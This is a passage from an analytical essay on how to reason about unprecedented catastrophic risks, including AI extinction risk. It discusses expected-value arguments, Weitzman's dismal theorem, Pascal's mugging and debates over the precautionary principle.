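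In 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels foresaw their long-run effects, and that nobody can foresee those of AI either. He considered extinction one distant possibility among many, and thought it seems likelier than it is because destruction is easy to describe. He concluded that "we should take the plunge".

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that if we have no idea what will happen, we have no grounds for expecting it to be fine. He asks readers to imagine an alien starship 100 miles long approaching the Earth. There is no base rate for such visits, but few people would conclude that there was nothing to worry about. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want, including killing us, would not make that outcome 1% likely, because the possibilities need not be equally probable. A lack of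 proof does not make the chance zero either. He recalls that early in 2020, doctors dismissed worries that the new coronavirus could spread between people because no study had shown it.

Alexander is right that uncertainty alone doesn't imply safety, but Cowen's examples also suggest that societies usually gain from adopting powerful technologies, even when they can't predict the results. Alexander answers this reference-class argument with another, that whenever a more intelligent human species appeared, it wiped out its predecessor. His argument is also doubtful, because many of those older species probably evolved into the newer ones or died out for other reasons.

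Alexander also says that someone with no information about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. The right probability depends on how the possibilities are divided up, which is the same problem he finds in the list of alien motives. If you know only that a ball is red, blue or green, giving red a 50% chance would leave 25% for each of the others, and you would have no reason to treat red differently. He based his own estimate of 33% for extinction through AI on years of thinking about the subject rather than on ignorance.

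### Scenarios priced by insurers

*Dark Speculation* proposes a way to estimate risks that nobody has observed. One team would write detailed scenarios of AI disasters, and a separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. By repeating this process, the teams would gradually produce rough estimates for disasters that nobody had imagined before. The method is meant to correct the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future dangers only from past ones.

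The underwriters would use a standard insurance model in which the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each event. An analyst who used only past events would put the expected loss from an unprecedented disaster at zero. If the underwriters gave a scenario a 1 in 1,000 chance each year and a loss of $50 billion, it would add $50 million to the expected annual loss. Keeping the teams separate should help stop the writers from giving high probabilities to stories they have grown attached to.

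The proposal draws on a 2024 exercise in which the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that scattered radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta. The government specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. It asked only what the attack would cost, which insurers can estimate from property values and wage records, and not how likely it was. For an AI disaster, the probability is harder to estimate than the losses, and underwriters have no claims history to work from. Detail can also mislead, because it makes a story more convincing even though each added detail makes the story less likely.

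### What failed prophecies show

People who distrust all these estimates often point to the many disasters that experts and prophets wrongly predicted. False alarms are a good reason to trust a forecaster less, but how much less depends on how often the same forecaster warns about things that turn out to be dangerous.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 new technologies are dangerous. A panel of scientists warns about nine of the ten, but also about 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Then 92% of its warnings are false alarms, yet a warning still raises the chance that a technology is dangerous from 1% to 8%. If a prophet condemns all 1,000, 99% of his warnings are false alarms. That share is only slightly higher than the panel's, but his warnings leave each technology's chance of being dangerous at 1%.

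Even the prophet's record is not evidence of safety. If his warnings are worthless, we should believe whatever we would have believed without them. The chance would fall below 1% only if he were more likely to warn about harmless technologies than dangerous ones.

A failed forecast is most relevant to other forecasts that use the same method. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines did happen, but food production grew much faster than he expected. His mistake is a good reason to doubt later forecasts of famine that also extrapolate population growth and neglect improvements in farming. It has no bearing on whether a mirror bacterium could evade the immune system, because that doesn't depend on how much food farmers can grow.

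False reassurances are as easy to collect as false alarms. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within about a day of reading a report of the remark. Neither a list of false reassurances nor a list of false alarms would show whether AI is dangerous. To learn how far to trust warnings in general, someone would have to collect warnings and reassurances without knowing which had turned out to be right.

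Predictions of human extinction can come true only once, so, as *Memetic Judo #1* points out, anyone able to check the record will find that every one has failed. On Teruji Thomas's account, our survival is still evidence against a high risk of extinction. But the failed predictions add nothing to that evidence. If fifty prophets had said the world would end in 1999, people surviving that year would be no stronger evidence against a high risk than if nobody had predicted anything.

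## Weighing small probabilities against very large losses

A homeowner whose house has never burned down may still buy fire insurance, because a small chance of losing the house can matter more than the certain cost of the premium. Supporters of prevention apply the same reasoning to global catastrophes, which doesn't require a precedent but does require estimates of the probability, the loss and the effect of the proposed measure.

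### Counting future generations

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between killing 99% and killing everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%, because survivors could rebuild and human history might go on for a billion years.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom calculates that if a billion people can live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, each for about a century, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million, would be worth 100 million lives in expectation. He also considers a future in which computers run minds like ours across the accessible universe, which could contain 10⁵² lives. Even if that estimate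 has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth far more than saving a billion people.

These figures assume that creating a happy life is as good as saving one, which many people reject, and that a life is worth the same whenever it is lived. Governments effectively reject the second assumption when they discount future benefits. At 3% a year, a life saved in 500 years counts for less than a millionth of a life saved today. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) uses a discount rate of zero in its main calculation, because ordinary rates would make human survival in the far future almost worthless.

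### Counting only people now alive

The argument can also work without counting future generations. The American judge Richard Posner was one of the first to apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to human extinction, in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). Shulman and Thornley use the same approach in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* to assess a ten-year American programme of vaccine research, monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research.

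"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and acknowledges that none has happened. Relying mainly on Toby Ord's estimates, it puts the risk of one from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next ten years would then be about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

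They assume that the programme would cost $400 billion and cut the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Fall in each American's risk of death (0.1 points × 5/9) | About 0.055 points |
| Expected lives saved among 330 million Americans | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after ten years' discounting at 7% | $646 billion |
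| Part of that value going to Americans alive today | $517 billion |

The programme is therefore worth its cost even without counting the benefits to foreigners or future generations. Several of the assumptions are cautious. With a higher official value for a life, a 3% discount rate and a cut of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley think more realistic, the benefits are about 20 times the cost.

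The weakest figure is the 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This is a judgement, and its plausibility depends on the size of the risk. If the risk is 1.85%, the programme has to remove only about a twentieth of it to achieve the cut. If the risk is below about 0.08%, the benefits to living Americans would not cover the programme's $400 billion cost even if it removed the risk entirely.

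A precedent can justify part of the programme. COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, by one estimate. If a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year. The programme's pandemic measures would cost less than that, so a government could justify funding them without forecasting a larger disaster.

Shulman and Thornley think governments should not use Bostrom's kind of argument, because it would justify excessive sacrifices. If the loss of future generations outweighs almost everything else, a government should cut pensions and medical care to build self-sufficient underground colonies, even if these would reduce the risk only slightly. Most voters would refuse, though they might agree to pay for some cheaper refuges.

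### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Cost-benefit analysis usually assumes that analysts know how quickly the probability of a disaster falls as its size increases. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) concluded that if they have to estimate this from limited data, the expected loss can be infinite. He called this result the *dismal theorem*.

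The theorem uses a standard formula for how much good people get from consumption, C:

utility = C^(1 − η) / (1 − η)

Here η (eta) measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, utility is −1/C, where C is consumption. With today's consumption set at 1, utility is −1 today, −2 if consumption halves and −1,000 if it falls to a thousandth of today's level. Utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

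Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve. If analysts know how wide the curve is, extreme losses are so improbable that the expected loss is finite. But if they have to estimate the width from a few observations, they can't rule out a curve much wider than the data suggest. Averaging over all the possible widths gives a new curve, called a Student-t distribution, with a heavy tail. (Economists often say "fat tail".)

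The table compares the two, with η set to 2. The last two columns show the badness of each outcome multiplied by its relative likelihood, scaled so that both start at 10. The heavy tail is one you would get from very little data.

| Future consumption compared with today | Badness (1/C) | Badness × likelihood, known width | Badness × likelihood, estimated width |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 10 | 10 | 10 |
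| A hundredth | 100 | 0.04 | 6 |
| A thousandth | 1,000 | 0.0000006 | 12 |
| A ten-thousandth | 10,000 | Almost 0 | 39 |
| A hundred-thousandth | 100,000 | Almost 0 | 160 |

Analysts can ignore the worst outcomes if they know the width of the distribution, but if they have estimated it, each further step down eventually adds more to the expected loss than the one before, so the expected loss has no upper limit. More data makes the tail thinner, so these additions start to grow further down, but no finite amount of data prevents that growth. Strictly, Weitzman proved the result for the value of one more unit of future consumption, which becomes infinite for any η above zero.

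Weitzman applied this to climate change. He combined 22 studies of how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, and inferred about a 5% chance of more than 7°C and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. After allowing for gases released from thawing soils, he used a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", but he thought their vagueness was a reason to take the danger more seriously, because it raises the probability of extreme warming. Later evidence has lowered that probability. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the very likely range for a doubling at 2°C to 5°C, not counting such slow releases of gas.

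He didn't think society should pay an infinite price. To get a finite answer, he put a limit on how bad the loss of civilisation could be, much as governments put a value on a life. The recommended policy depends heavily on that limit, which nobody knows how to set.

William Nordhaus (2010), another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. The result depends heavily on the utility formula. If the formula treats zero consumption as infinitely bad, people should give up nearly everything they have to remove even a one in a trillion trillion chance of it, and nobody behaves that way. Nordhaus also thought Weitzman's climate disaster required several improbable things at once: a very sensitive climate, very high damages, and governments that ignored the warning signs for decades.

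Robert Pindyck argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that if there is a limit to how much one more unit of consumption can be worth to a ruined society, the expected loss is finite, and a thin-tailed distribution can justify as much spending as a heavy-tailed one. Policy should depend on how likely the very bad outcomes are and how bad they would be, and he thought these could justify strong action without a heavy tail.

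These replies show that the infinite result cannot guide policy, but they do not refute the more modest claim that a small chance of disaster can dominate the calculation. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the mathematics. He compared a government that hears conflicting expert advice to a homeowner with two advisers, only one of whom recommends full fire insurance. The homeowner, he argued, should not toss a coin just because both advisers seem equally credible.

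*Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall 2017, workshop draft) gives a similar example with numbers. One adviser puts the yearly chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000 and the other at 1 in 1,000, and you think the first is 60% likely to be right. A $500,000 payout then has an expected value of about $230 a year, so insurance at $200 is worth buying, even though the adviser you trust more would advise against it.

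### Several catastrophes at once

Analysts usually assess one danger at a time. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that this can give the wrong answer when prevention is expensive.

In the simplest example, two disasters are certain to happen, and each will halve future consumption. Society can prevent either one by giving up 35% of its consumption both now and later. Each measure looks worthwhile on its own, because people would give up as much as 40%. The table uses the same utility formula with η = 2 and adds up utility over the two periods.

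| Disasters prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 25% | −5.00 |
| One | 65% | 32.5% | −4.62 |
| Both | 42% | 42% | −4.73 |

Preventing one is best. Once people have paid for it they are poorer, so giving up another 35% hurts them more. Martin and Pindyck summarise the general rule as "benefits add, costs multiply". If B is the benefit of preventing a disaster and K is the cost, both measured as proportional changes in utility, society should choose the set of disasters that maximises:

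(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of all the (1 + K)s)

Choosing which disasters to prevent by starting with the worst and working down the list can also fail. In one example with three disasters, the best choice is to prevent the two lesser ones and not the worst.

Martin and Pindyck also made rough estimates, which they call speculative, for seven dangers: a very deadly virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Averting each one passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. With η at 2, the rule selects five to avert and leaves out climate change and earthquakes. With η at 4, it includes climate change but not bioterrorism. The selection therefore depends heavily on η, whose value economists dispute.

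Paying for a cheap measure hardly affects the case for paying for others. Shulman and Thornley's programme, for example, would cost little more than a thousandth of American output over the decade. The effect matters for anyone who wants to spend a tenth of the world's income on each of several dangers.

### Whether a high risk strengthens the case

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues that a high risk of extinction can weaken the case for preventing it, because a high risk means that humanity probably has a short future. People who think extinction is likely usually conclude instead that preventing it is especially valuable.

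He starts with a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives has value v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only 4v. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr, and the value of the whole future rises in proportion. The gain is:

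v(1 − r)/r × fr/(1 − r) = f·v

The gain does not depend on the risk r. If r is 20% and we cut this century's risk by a tenth (f = 10%), the risk falls to 18% and the value of the future rises from 4v to 4.1v, a gain of 0.1v. If r is 2%, the same proportional cut lowers the risk to 1.8% and raises the value from 49v to 49.1v, which is also a gain of 0.1v. Cutting a high risk by a tenth is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is worth less. If we instead cut the risk by one percentage point, the gain is smaller when the risk is high.

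A tenth of a century of all human life is still an enormous benefit. Thorstad disputes the stronger claim that the benefit is astronomical, so large that even a minute cut in risk outweighs any ordinary good. In this model, cutting the risk by a trillionth is worth a trillionth of a century of all human life, which may be worth less than lifting several people out of poverty. His argument does not affect Shulman and Thornley's calculation, which does not rely on the far future.

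He also tries assumptions that favour prevention. If the value of a century grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth 0.5v. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5v. If value stays constant but we could cut the risk by 10% in every future century, the gain would be about 0.56v. None of these comes close to Bostrom's figures. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives require humanity to last for 10 million centuries, but at a 20% risk per century, its chance of lasting even 100 centuries is about one in 5 billion.

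The best reply is that the risk may be high now and low later. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the dangerous stage the "time of perils", when a civilisation has powerful technology and hasn't yet learned to control it. If that stage lasts N centuries and the future after it is worth V_safe, cutting this century's risk by f is worth:

f·v·[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r·(1 − r)^(N − 1)·V_safe

The table gives the value of a 10% cut when the risk during the time of perils is 20% per century.

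| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Prevention becomes extremely valuable only if the danger passes quickly and the later risk is tiny. If the time of perils lasts two centuries and the later risk is one in 10 million per century, the same cut in risk would be worth about 160,000v.

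Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall this way. Sagan and Ord hope humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad thinks they don't explain how greater wisdom would reduce the risk a thousandfold. More unity would help, since each country now protects mainly its own people. But India and China each contain more than 15% of humanity, so uniting the world would make humanity's survival at most about seven times as important to them. For the United States, which has about 4%, the increase would still be only about 25-fold.

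Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that as people grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad thinks this is the best case for the hypothesis. However, Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the people most worried about extinction blame technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could deflect one towards it. Countries also tend to underspend on protection that benefits everyone. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates that these are a tiny part of the risk.

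Thorstad leaves out the possibility that advanced AI will end the time of perils by managing the other risks. This is an important gap, because many people who fear AI also expect it to have that power if it goes well. A supporter of prevention could also reply that the hypothesis doesn't have to be likely, since a 1% chance of the version worth 160,000v still gives an expected gain of about 1,600v. That reply is valid if we accept expected value, but the conclusion then depends on an improbable story about an enormous future.

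### When the probability is tiny

In 2007 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described an extreme version of this problem, which he called *Pascal's mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people. If you give his story even a one in 10²⁴ chance of being true and he threatens 10³⁰ people, the expected death toll from refusing is a million. If you assign a lower probability, he can offset it by threatening more people.

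The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that people should try to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Rendall explains that infinite stakes give no guidance, because every choice has some chance of an infinite gain or loss. Some other god might punish believers, and someone who ignores the argument might end up believing anyway. The same would be true of climate policy if a catastrophe were infinitely bad. Burning more fuel might cause one, but cutting emissions might conceivably lead to a depression and then to nuclear war. If the loss is finite, we can compare the probabilities, and a known mechanism makes higher emissions more dangerous.

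The mugger's threat is finite, however, so this doesn't fully answer him. Philosophers use *fanaticism* for the view that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome is better than any ordinary good that is certain. Fanaticism is hard to avoid, even though it sounds absurd. Suppose you give up a certainty of saving one life for a 99% chance of saving ten. Someone then keeps offering to multiply the number of lives by ten in return for 1% of your remaining chance of success. Each trade looks good, but after 2,300 of them you have about one chance in 11 billion of saving anybody.

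Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas use a sequence like this to show that every way of avoiding its conclusion is unattractive. You must either say that at some point a slight fall in probability outweighs a vast gain, or deny that the last option is better than the first even though each is better than the one before. Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), concludes that we should accept fanaticism. A more familiar defence of expected value is that following it gives the best results over many gambles. That works for an insurer with thousands of customers, but nobody can repeat a gamble with one chance in 11 billion often enough to expect a win.

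The simplest alternative is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000. This was roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, and Buffon thought it reasonable for such a man to ignore it. The philosopher Bradley Monton (2019) suggests about one in 2 quadrillion for himself. Any threshold is hard to apply to risks that can be divided. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a reactor accident might consist of 100 different faults with a 1 in 100,000 chance each. Someone who applied Buffon's threshold to each fault would ignore the whole danger, so anyone using a threshold also needs a rule for grouping outcomes.

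Another proposal is to put an upper limit on value, so that each extra billion lives adds less than the last. The mugger then can't make his threat arbitrarily bad, but someone who thought total value was already close to the limit would hardly care whether another billion people lived or died. The economist Robin Hanson suggested lowering the probability instead. Very few people can ever decide the fate of 10³⁰ others, so the chance that you are one of them should shrink as the number grows. The same reasoning would reduce Bostrom's largest figures, which imply that people alive now can affect 10⁵² lives.

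There is no agreed probability at which the problem begins. Buffon's threshold seems too high, since drivers wear seat belts on trips where the chance of death is about one in 10 million. Bostrom's one in 100 million reduction in risk falls between Buffon's threshold and Monton's, and his reduction of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is far below both.

Advocates of prevention mostly deny that their case depends on tiny probabilities. Yudkowsky complained in 2009 that people compare any argument about a huge payoff to Pascal's wager, although the wager is suspicious because its probability is tiny. Shulman and Thornley estimate that their programme has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Even the superforecasters of 2022 gave extinction through AI a 0.38% chance by 2100, and a measure that removed a tenth of that risk would have about a 1 in 2,600 chance of preventing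 extinction. Critics can still object that these estimates are unreliable, which is different from saying that the probabilities are too small to count.

The denial that the probabilities are tiny is less convincing for individuals. If a $400 billion programme has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and every dollar contributes equally, a $1,000 donation has about one chance in 400 billion of making the difference. But each taxpayer who helps fund a flood barrier also has a tiny chance of making the difference, and few people think that is a reason not to build one.

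## Precautionary principles and their critics

Calculating an expected value requires a probability, and officials sometimes leave a danger out when they don't have one. In 2002 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental review of a proposed nuclear waste storage facility, because nobody could put a number on the risk. In *Uncertainty*, Farber (2011) thinks the Commission believed that a problem doesn't matter unless someone can measure it. Precautionary principles are rules for acting against a serious threat before anyone can measure it or prove that it is real.

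### From Rio to Wingspread

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective steps to protect the environment. A government that refused to act just because a disaster had never happened would probably be relying on that reason, since the lack of a precedent is one source of scientific uncertainty. But it could still refuse because the measure cost too much.

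Later versions are more demanding. A group of scientists and activists wrote the Wingspread Statement in 1998. The statement, which the American environmental health network SEHN publishes, calls for precautionary measures even when cause and effect are not fully established, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) quotes a 2005 UNESCO version that applies to "morally unacceptable harm". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has described an even stricter version, which a trade-law blogger quotes in *The Precautionary Principle* (2006).

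| Version | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Threats of serious or irreversible damage | Uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures |
| UNESCO, 2005 | Morally unacceptable harm that is plausible but uncertain | People must act to avoid or reduce the harm |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Threats to health or the environment | People should take precautions, and the proposer bears the burden of proof |
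| Sunstein's strict version | Significant but very uncertain damage | Nobody may go ahead until evidence shows that the damage won't happen |

The burden of proof is especially hard to meet for a technology nobody has tried. If a regulator wanted evidence that it had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, the 3/n rule would require about 30,000 years without one, and a ban would prevent anyone from starting that record. Developers could meet the burden only by explaining why the technology can't cause the disaster, as physicists did for the atomic bomb and the colliders.

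UNESCO's wording raises the question of what makes a harm morally unacceptable. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar discuss one answer, which is that the harm may fall on people who never agreed to the risk. You may play Russian roulette with your own head if you think it worthwhile, but not with someone else's, even if the gun has millions of chambers. A global catastrophe would certainly affect such people. But every car journey also puts people at risk without their agreement, and a person who dies because a regulator delayed a new medicine didn't agree to the delay either.

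### Choosing the least bad worst outcome

Some philosophers have turned the principle into an exact rule called *maximin*, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule does not use probabilities, so people can apply it when they have none.

In this example, a laboratory has to decide whether to run an experiment on a new microbe. The numbers are lives saved or lost.

| | The microbe is harmless | The microbe escapes and spreads | Worst outcome |
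|---|---|---|---|
| Run the experiment | +10 | −1,000,000 | −1,000,000 |
| Don't run it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone using maximin would not run the experiment, which seems sensible when it might save ten lives or kill a million people. But they would still refuse if the experiment would save 900,000 lives as long as the microbe was harmless, or if they learned that the microbe had only one chance in a trillion of escaping.

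Maximin becomes useless if every conceivable outcome counts. A supporter of the experiment could imagine a future plague that would kill 2 million people unless doctors had the experiment's results. Maximin would favour running the experiment, because the worst outcome of not running it is worse than the worst outcome of running it. An opponent could then reverse the answer by imagining terrorists who use the results to kill 3 million, even though neither side has learned anything about the microbe.

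Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, three of which he adapts from the philosopher John Rawls:

- People have no probabilities for the outcomes, or good reason to distrust the ones they have.
- They care little about any gains beyond what the safest option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they could not accept.
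- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

None of these requires a precedent. The table applies them to three dangers, taking the safest option for each to be a system for deflecting asteroids, a ban on making mirror bacteria, and a halt to developing more advanced AI.

| Condition | Large asteroid impact | Mirror bacteria | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reliable probabilities | No | Yes | Yes, on most views |
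| Little to gain from taking the risk | Yes, only the money saved | Probably | No |
| Unacceptable outcomes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Realistic outcomes | Yes | Probably | Disputed |

Mirror bacteria come closest to meeting all four conditions. Chemists can pursue most of the useful drugs with mirror molecules alone, so a ban on whole mirror cells would give up little. Astronomers can estimate the probability of an asteroid impact, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis works for asteroids. AI mainly fails the second condition, because many people expect it to cure diseases or end poverty and care a great deal about those gains. Someone who thinks life is already good enough without those gains could disagree.

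Gardiner thinks climate change plausibly meets his conditions, but critics reply that few other cases do. *There Is No Core to Precaution* (2009) argues that no single rule captures people's intuitions about precaution, and that a handful of practices from navigation, used together, work better.

### When a possibility is real enough

The demand for a precedent could return through Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic. A critic could accept the rest of the principle and insist that an outcome is realistic only if something like it has happened before.

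The philosopher Jeroen Hopster, using examples from climate science, argues that people should test whether a threat is plausible before they consider how bad it would be. If a threat passes that test, a worse harm justifies acting on weaker evidence. A threat that fails should be disregarded, however terrible it would be. Hopster sees no credible scientific basis for the fear that 5G phone networks will ruin the health of millions, so he treats the number of possible victims as irrelevant.

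On his account, a past case can make a threat plausible, but so can a good understanding of the mechanism, separate lines of evidence that point the same way, or agreement among experts. For example, nobody has watched the West Antarctic ice sheet collapse, but glaciologists take the possibility seriously because they understand how it could happen and estimate that it would eventually raise sea level by about 3.3 metres. If a precedent were required, the principle could never apply to the first disaster of any kind.

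Hopster doesn't say how much evidence is enough, which he regards as partly a moral and political question. He addresses a puzzle about doubtful evidence from the philosophers Adam Carter and Martin Peterson. If a climate model gives an 18% chance that the ice sheet will start to collapse by 2050, and you have only 50% confidence in the model, multiplying the two gives 9%. The less you trust the model, the weaker the case for precaution seems to become, though many people think doubt is a reason to be more careful.

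Hopster thinks it is correct to multiply a model's probability for an outcome by the chance that the model is right, if the outcome stays the same. On this view, doubt about a forecast of one metre of sea-level rise can be a reason to prepare for two metres, but it makes any particular worst case less likely. This answer is incomplete, because the ice sheet could also collapse if the model is wrong. If the model gives an 18% chance of collapse and has a 50% chance of being right, and you would put the chance of collapse at 4% if it is wrong, the rule that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg used for collider safety gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.5, or 11%. If the model had instead given a chance of 1%, the same doubt would raise your estimate to 2.5%. So doubting a reassuring argument can make even a fixed outcome more plausible.

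When scientists can give only a wide range for the probability of a catastrophe, such as 0.001% to 10%, Hopster says people should focus on the top of the range. This guards against wishful thinking, but it also gives anyone who wants a ban a reason to exaggerate how little is known, since more ignorance means a wider range with a higher top.

### Ruin

In 2014 Nassim Nicholas Taleb, the philosopher Rupert Read and three colleagues gave a different argument for precaution. They define *ruin* as a loss from which nobody can recover, and point out that a small risk of ruin becomes a large one if people take it often enough. If each exposure carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, the chance of ruin after 10,000 exposures is 63%. Benefits can't make up for this in the long run, because ruin ends them too.

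Taleb, Read and colleagues reserve the precautionary principle for harm that could spread across the whole world. They apply it to genetically modified crops, which they think could damage ecosystems everywhere, but not to nuclear power stations, since even a terrible accident would be local.

Ruin becomes certain in the long run only if the risk doesn't shrink quickly enough. If a new technology has a 1% chance of causing ruin in its first year, and the risk halves every year as people learn to control it, the total risk is just under 2%, however long they use it. It may still be wrong to accept a 2% chance of ruin, but people have to weigh it like any other risk. Avoiding new technology doesn't remove the risk of ruin either. A society without telescopes or vaccines would still face asteroids and plagues, and would be less able to stop them.

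Read argues in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* that people don't need a detailed forecast when the possible gain is small and the possible loss has no clear limit. If climate models are unreliable, as sceptics claim, the harm could be worse than predicted as well as milder, so he thinks the sceptics should be more cautious than everyone else. This is a good reply to anyone who treats uncertainty as a reason to do nothing. But he also claims that a danger nobody can calculate calls for more urgent action than one that scientists understand, which can't be true in general. A large asteroid with a 90% chance of hitting the Earth next year would be more urgent than almost any danger of unknown probability.

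### Precautions that create risks

Sunstein's main objection to the strong principle, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), is that it is "literally paralyzing", because regulation, inaction and everything in between can all create risks. Banning a pesticide may protect wildlife but let malaria spread. Rejecting nuclear power avoids reactor accidents but may mean burning more coal. Someone who applied the strong principle consistently would have to forbid both options in each case.

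Read replies that people should consider the dangers of an option as a whole. A man who never leaves his house for fear of traffic isn't being cautious, since he will probably become ill from lack of exercise. This answers the charge of paralysis, but it requires Read to concede much of Sunstein's point, because comparing the dangers of traffic and idleness requires at least a rough idea of how likely each is. Read accepts that the risks in this case are partly calculable, but thinks most decisions depend on judgement and values instead.

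Sunstein rejects some forms of precaution, but in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) he defends precautions against worst cases that could be catastrophic. One reason is that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of enormous losses. Another is that politicians tend to delay when the costs come now and the benefits come long after they have left office. He also thinks different reasoning may be appropriate when nobody can assign probabilities.

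Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls maximin "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it would usually make people worse off, but he allows four exceptions. In three of them, the worst outcomes are likely enough or bad enough for an ordinary calculation to justify eliminating them, so maximin adds nothing. The remaining exception is when regulators have no probabilities at all, and it is unsettled whether maximin is right even then. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, describes his closing paragraphs as a "mildly desperate" request for help, especially from decision theorists.

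### Whether the principle is incoherent

Peterson argued in 2006 that no reasonable version of the precautionary principle is consistent with other rules that sensible people accept. He began with a strict version, under which we should choose whichever option is less likely to end in catastrophe, and treat two options as equally good if they are equally likely to. This version runs into trouble when some catastrophes are worse than others.

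| | Chance that a billion people die | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2% | 1% |
| Option B | 1% | 2% |

Both options have a 3% chance of ending in catastrophe, so this version of the rule ranks them equally. But A is better, because it is less likely to end in the worse catastrophe. A defender of the rule can avoid this problem by dropping its second half and using the severity of the catastrophe to break ties.

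Peterson's other result is harder to avoid. It concerns a weaker rule, which applies only when the possible catastrophes are equally bad, their probabilities are not negligible, and one option is "sufficiently more likely" to cause one. Suppose a slow research programme has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a fast one has a 5% chance. If that difference is large enough, the rule forbids the fast programme, even if it is also much more likely to end most diseases. Anyone who thinks this benefit makes the extra risk acceptable therefore can't accept the rule.

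Peterson's original proof assumed that people can rank all their options, and that some gain would exactly balance the extra risk. The philosophers Thomas Boyer-Kassem and Daniel Steel objected that these assumptions fail in the cases the principle is meant for. People may be unable to measure survival and lesser goods on one scale, or to say exactly how much of one they would trade for the other.

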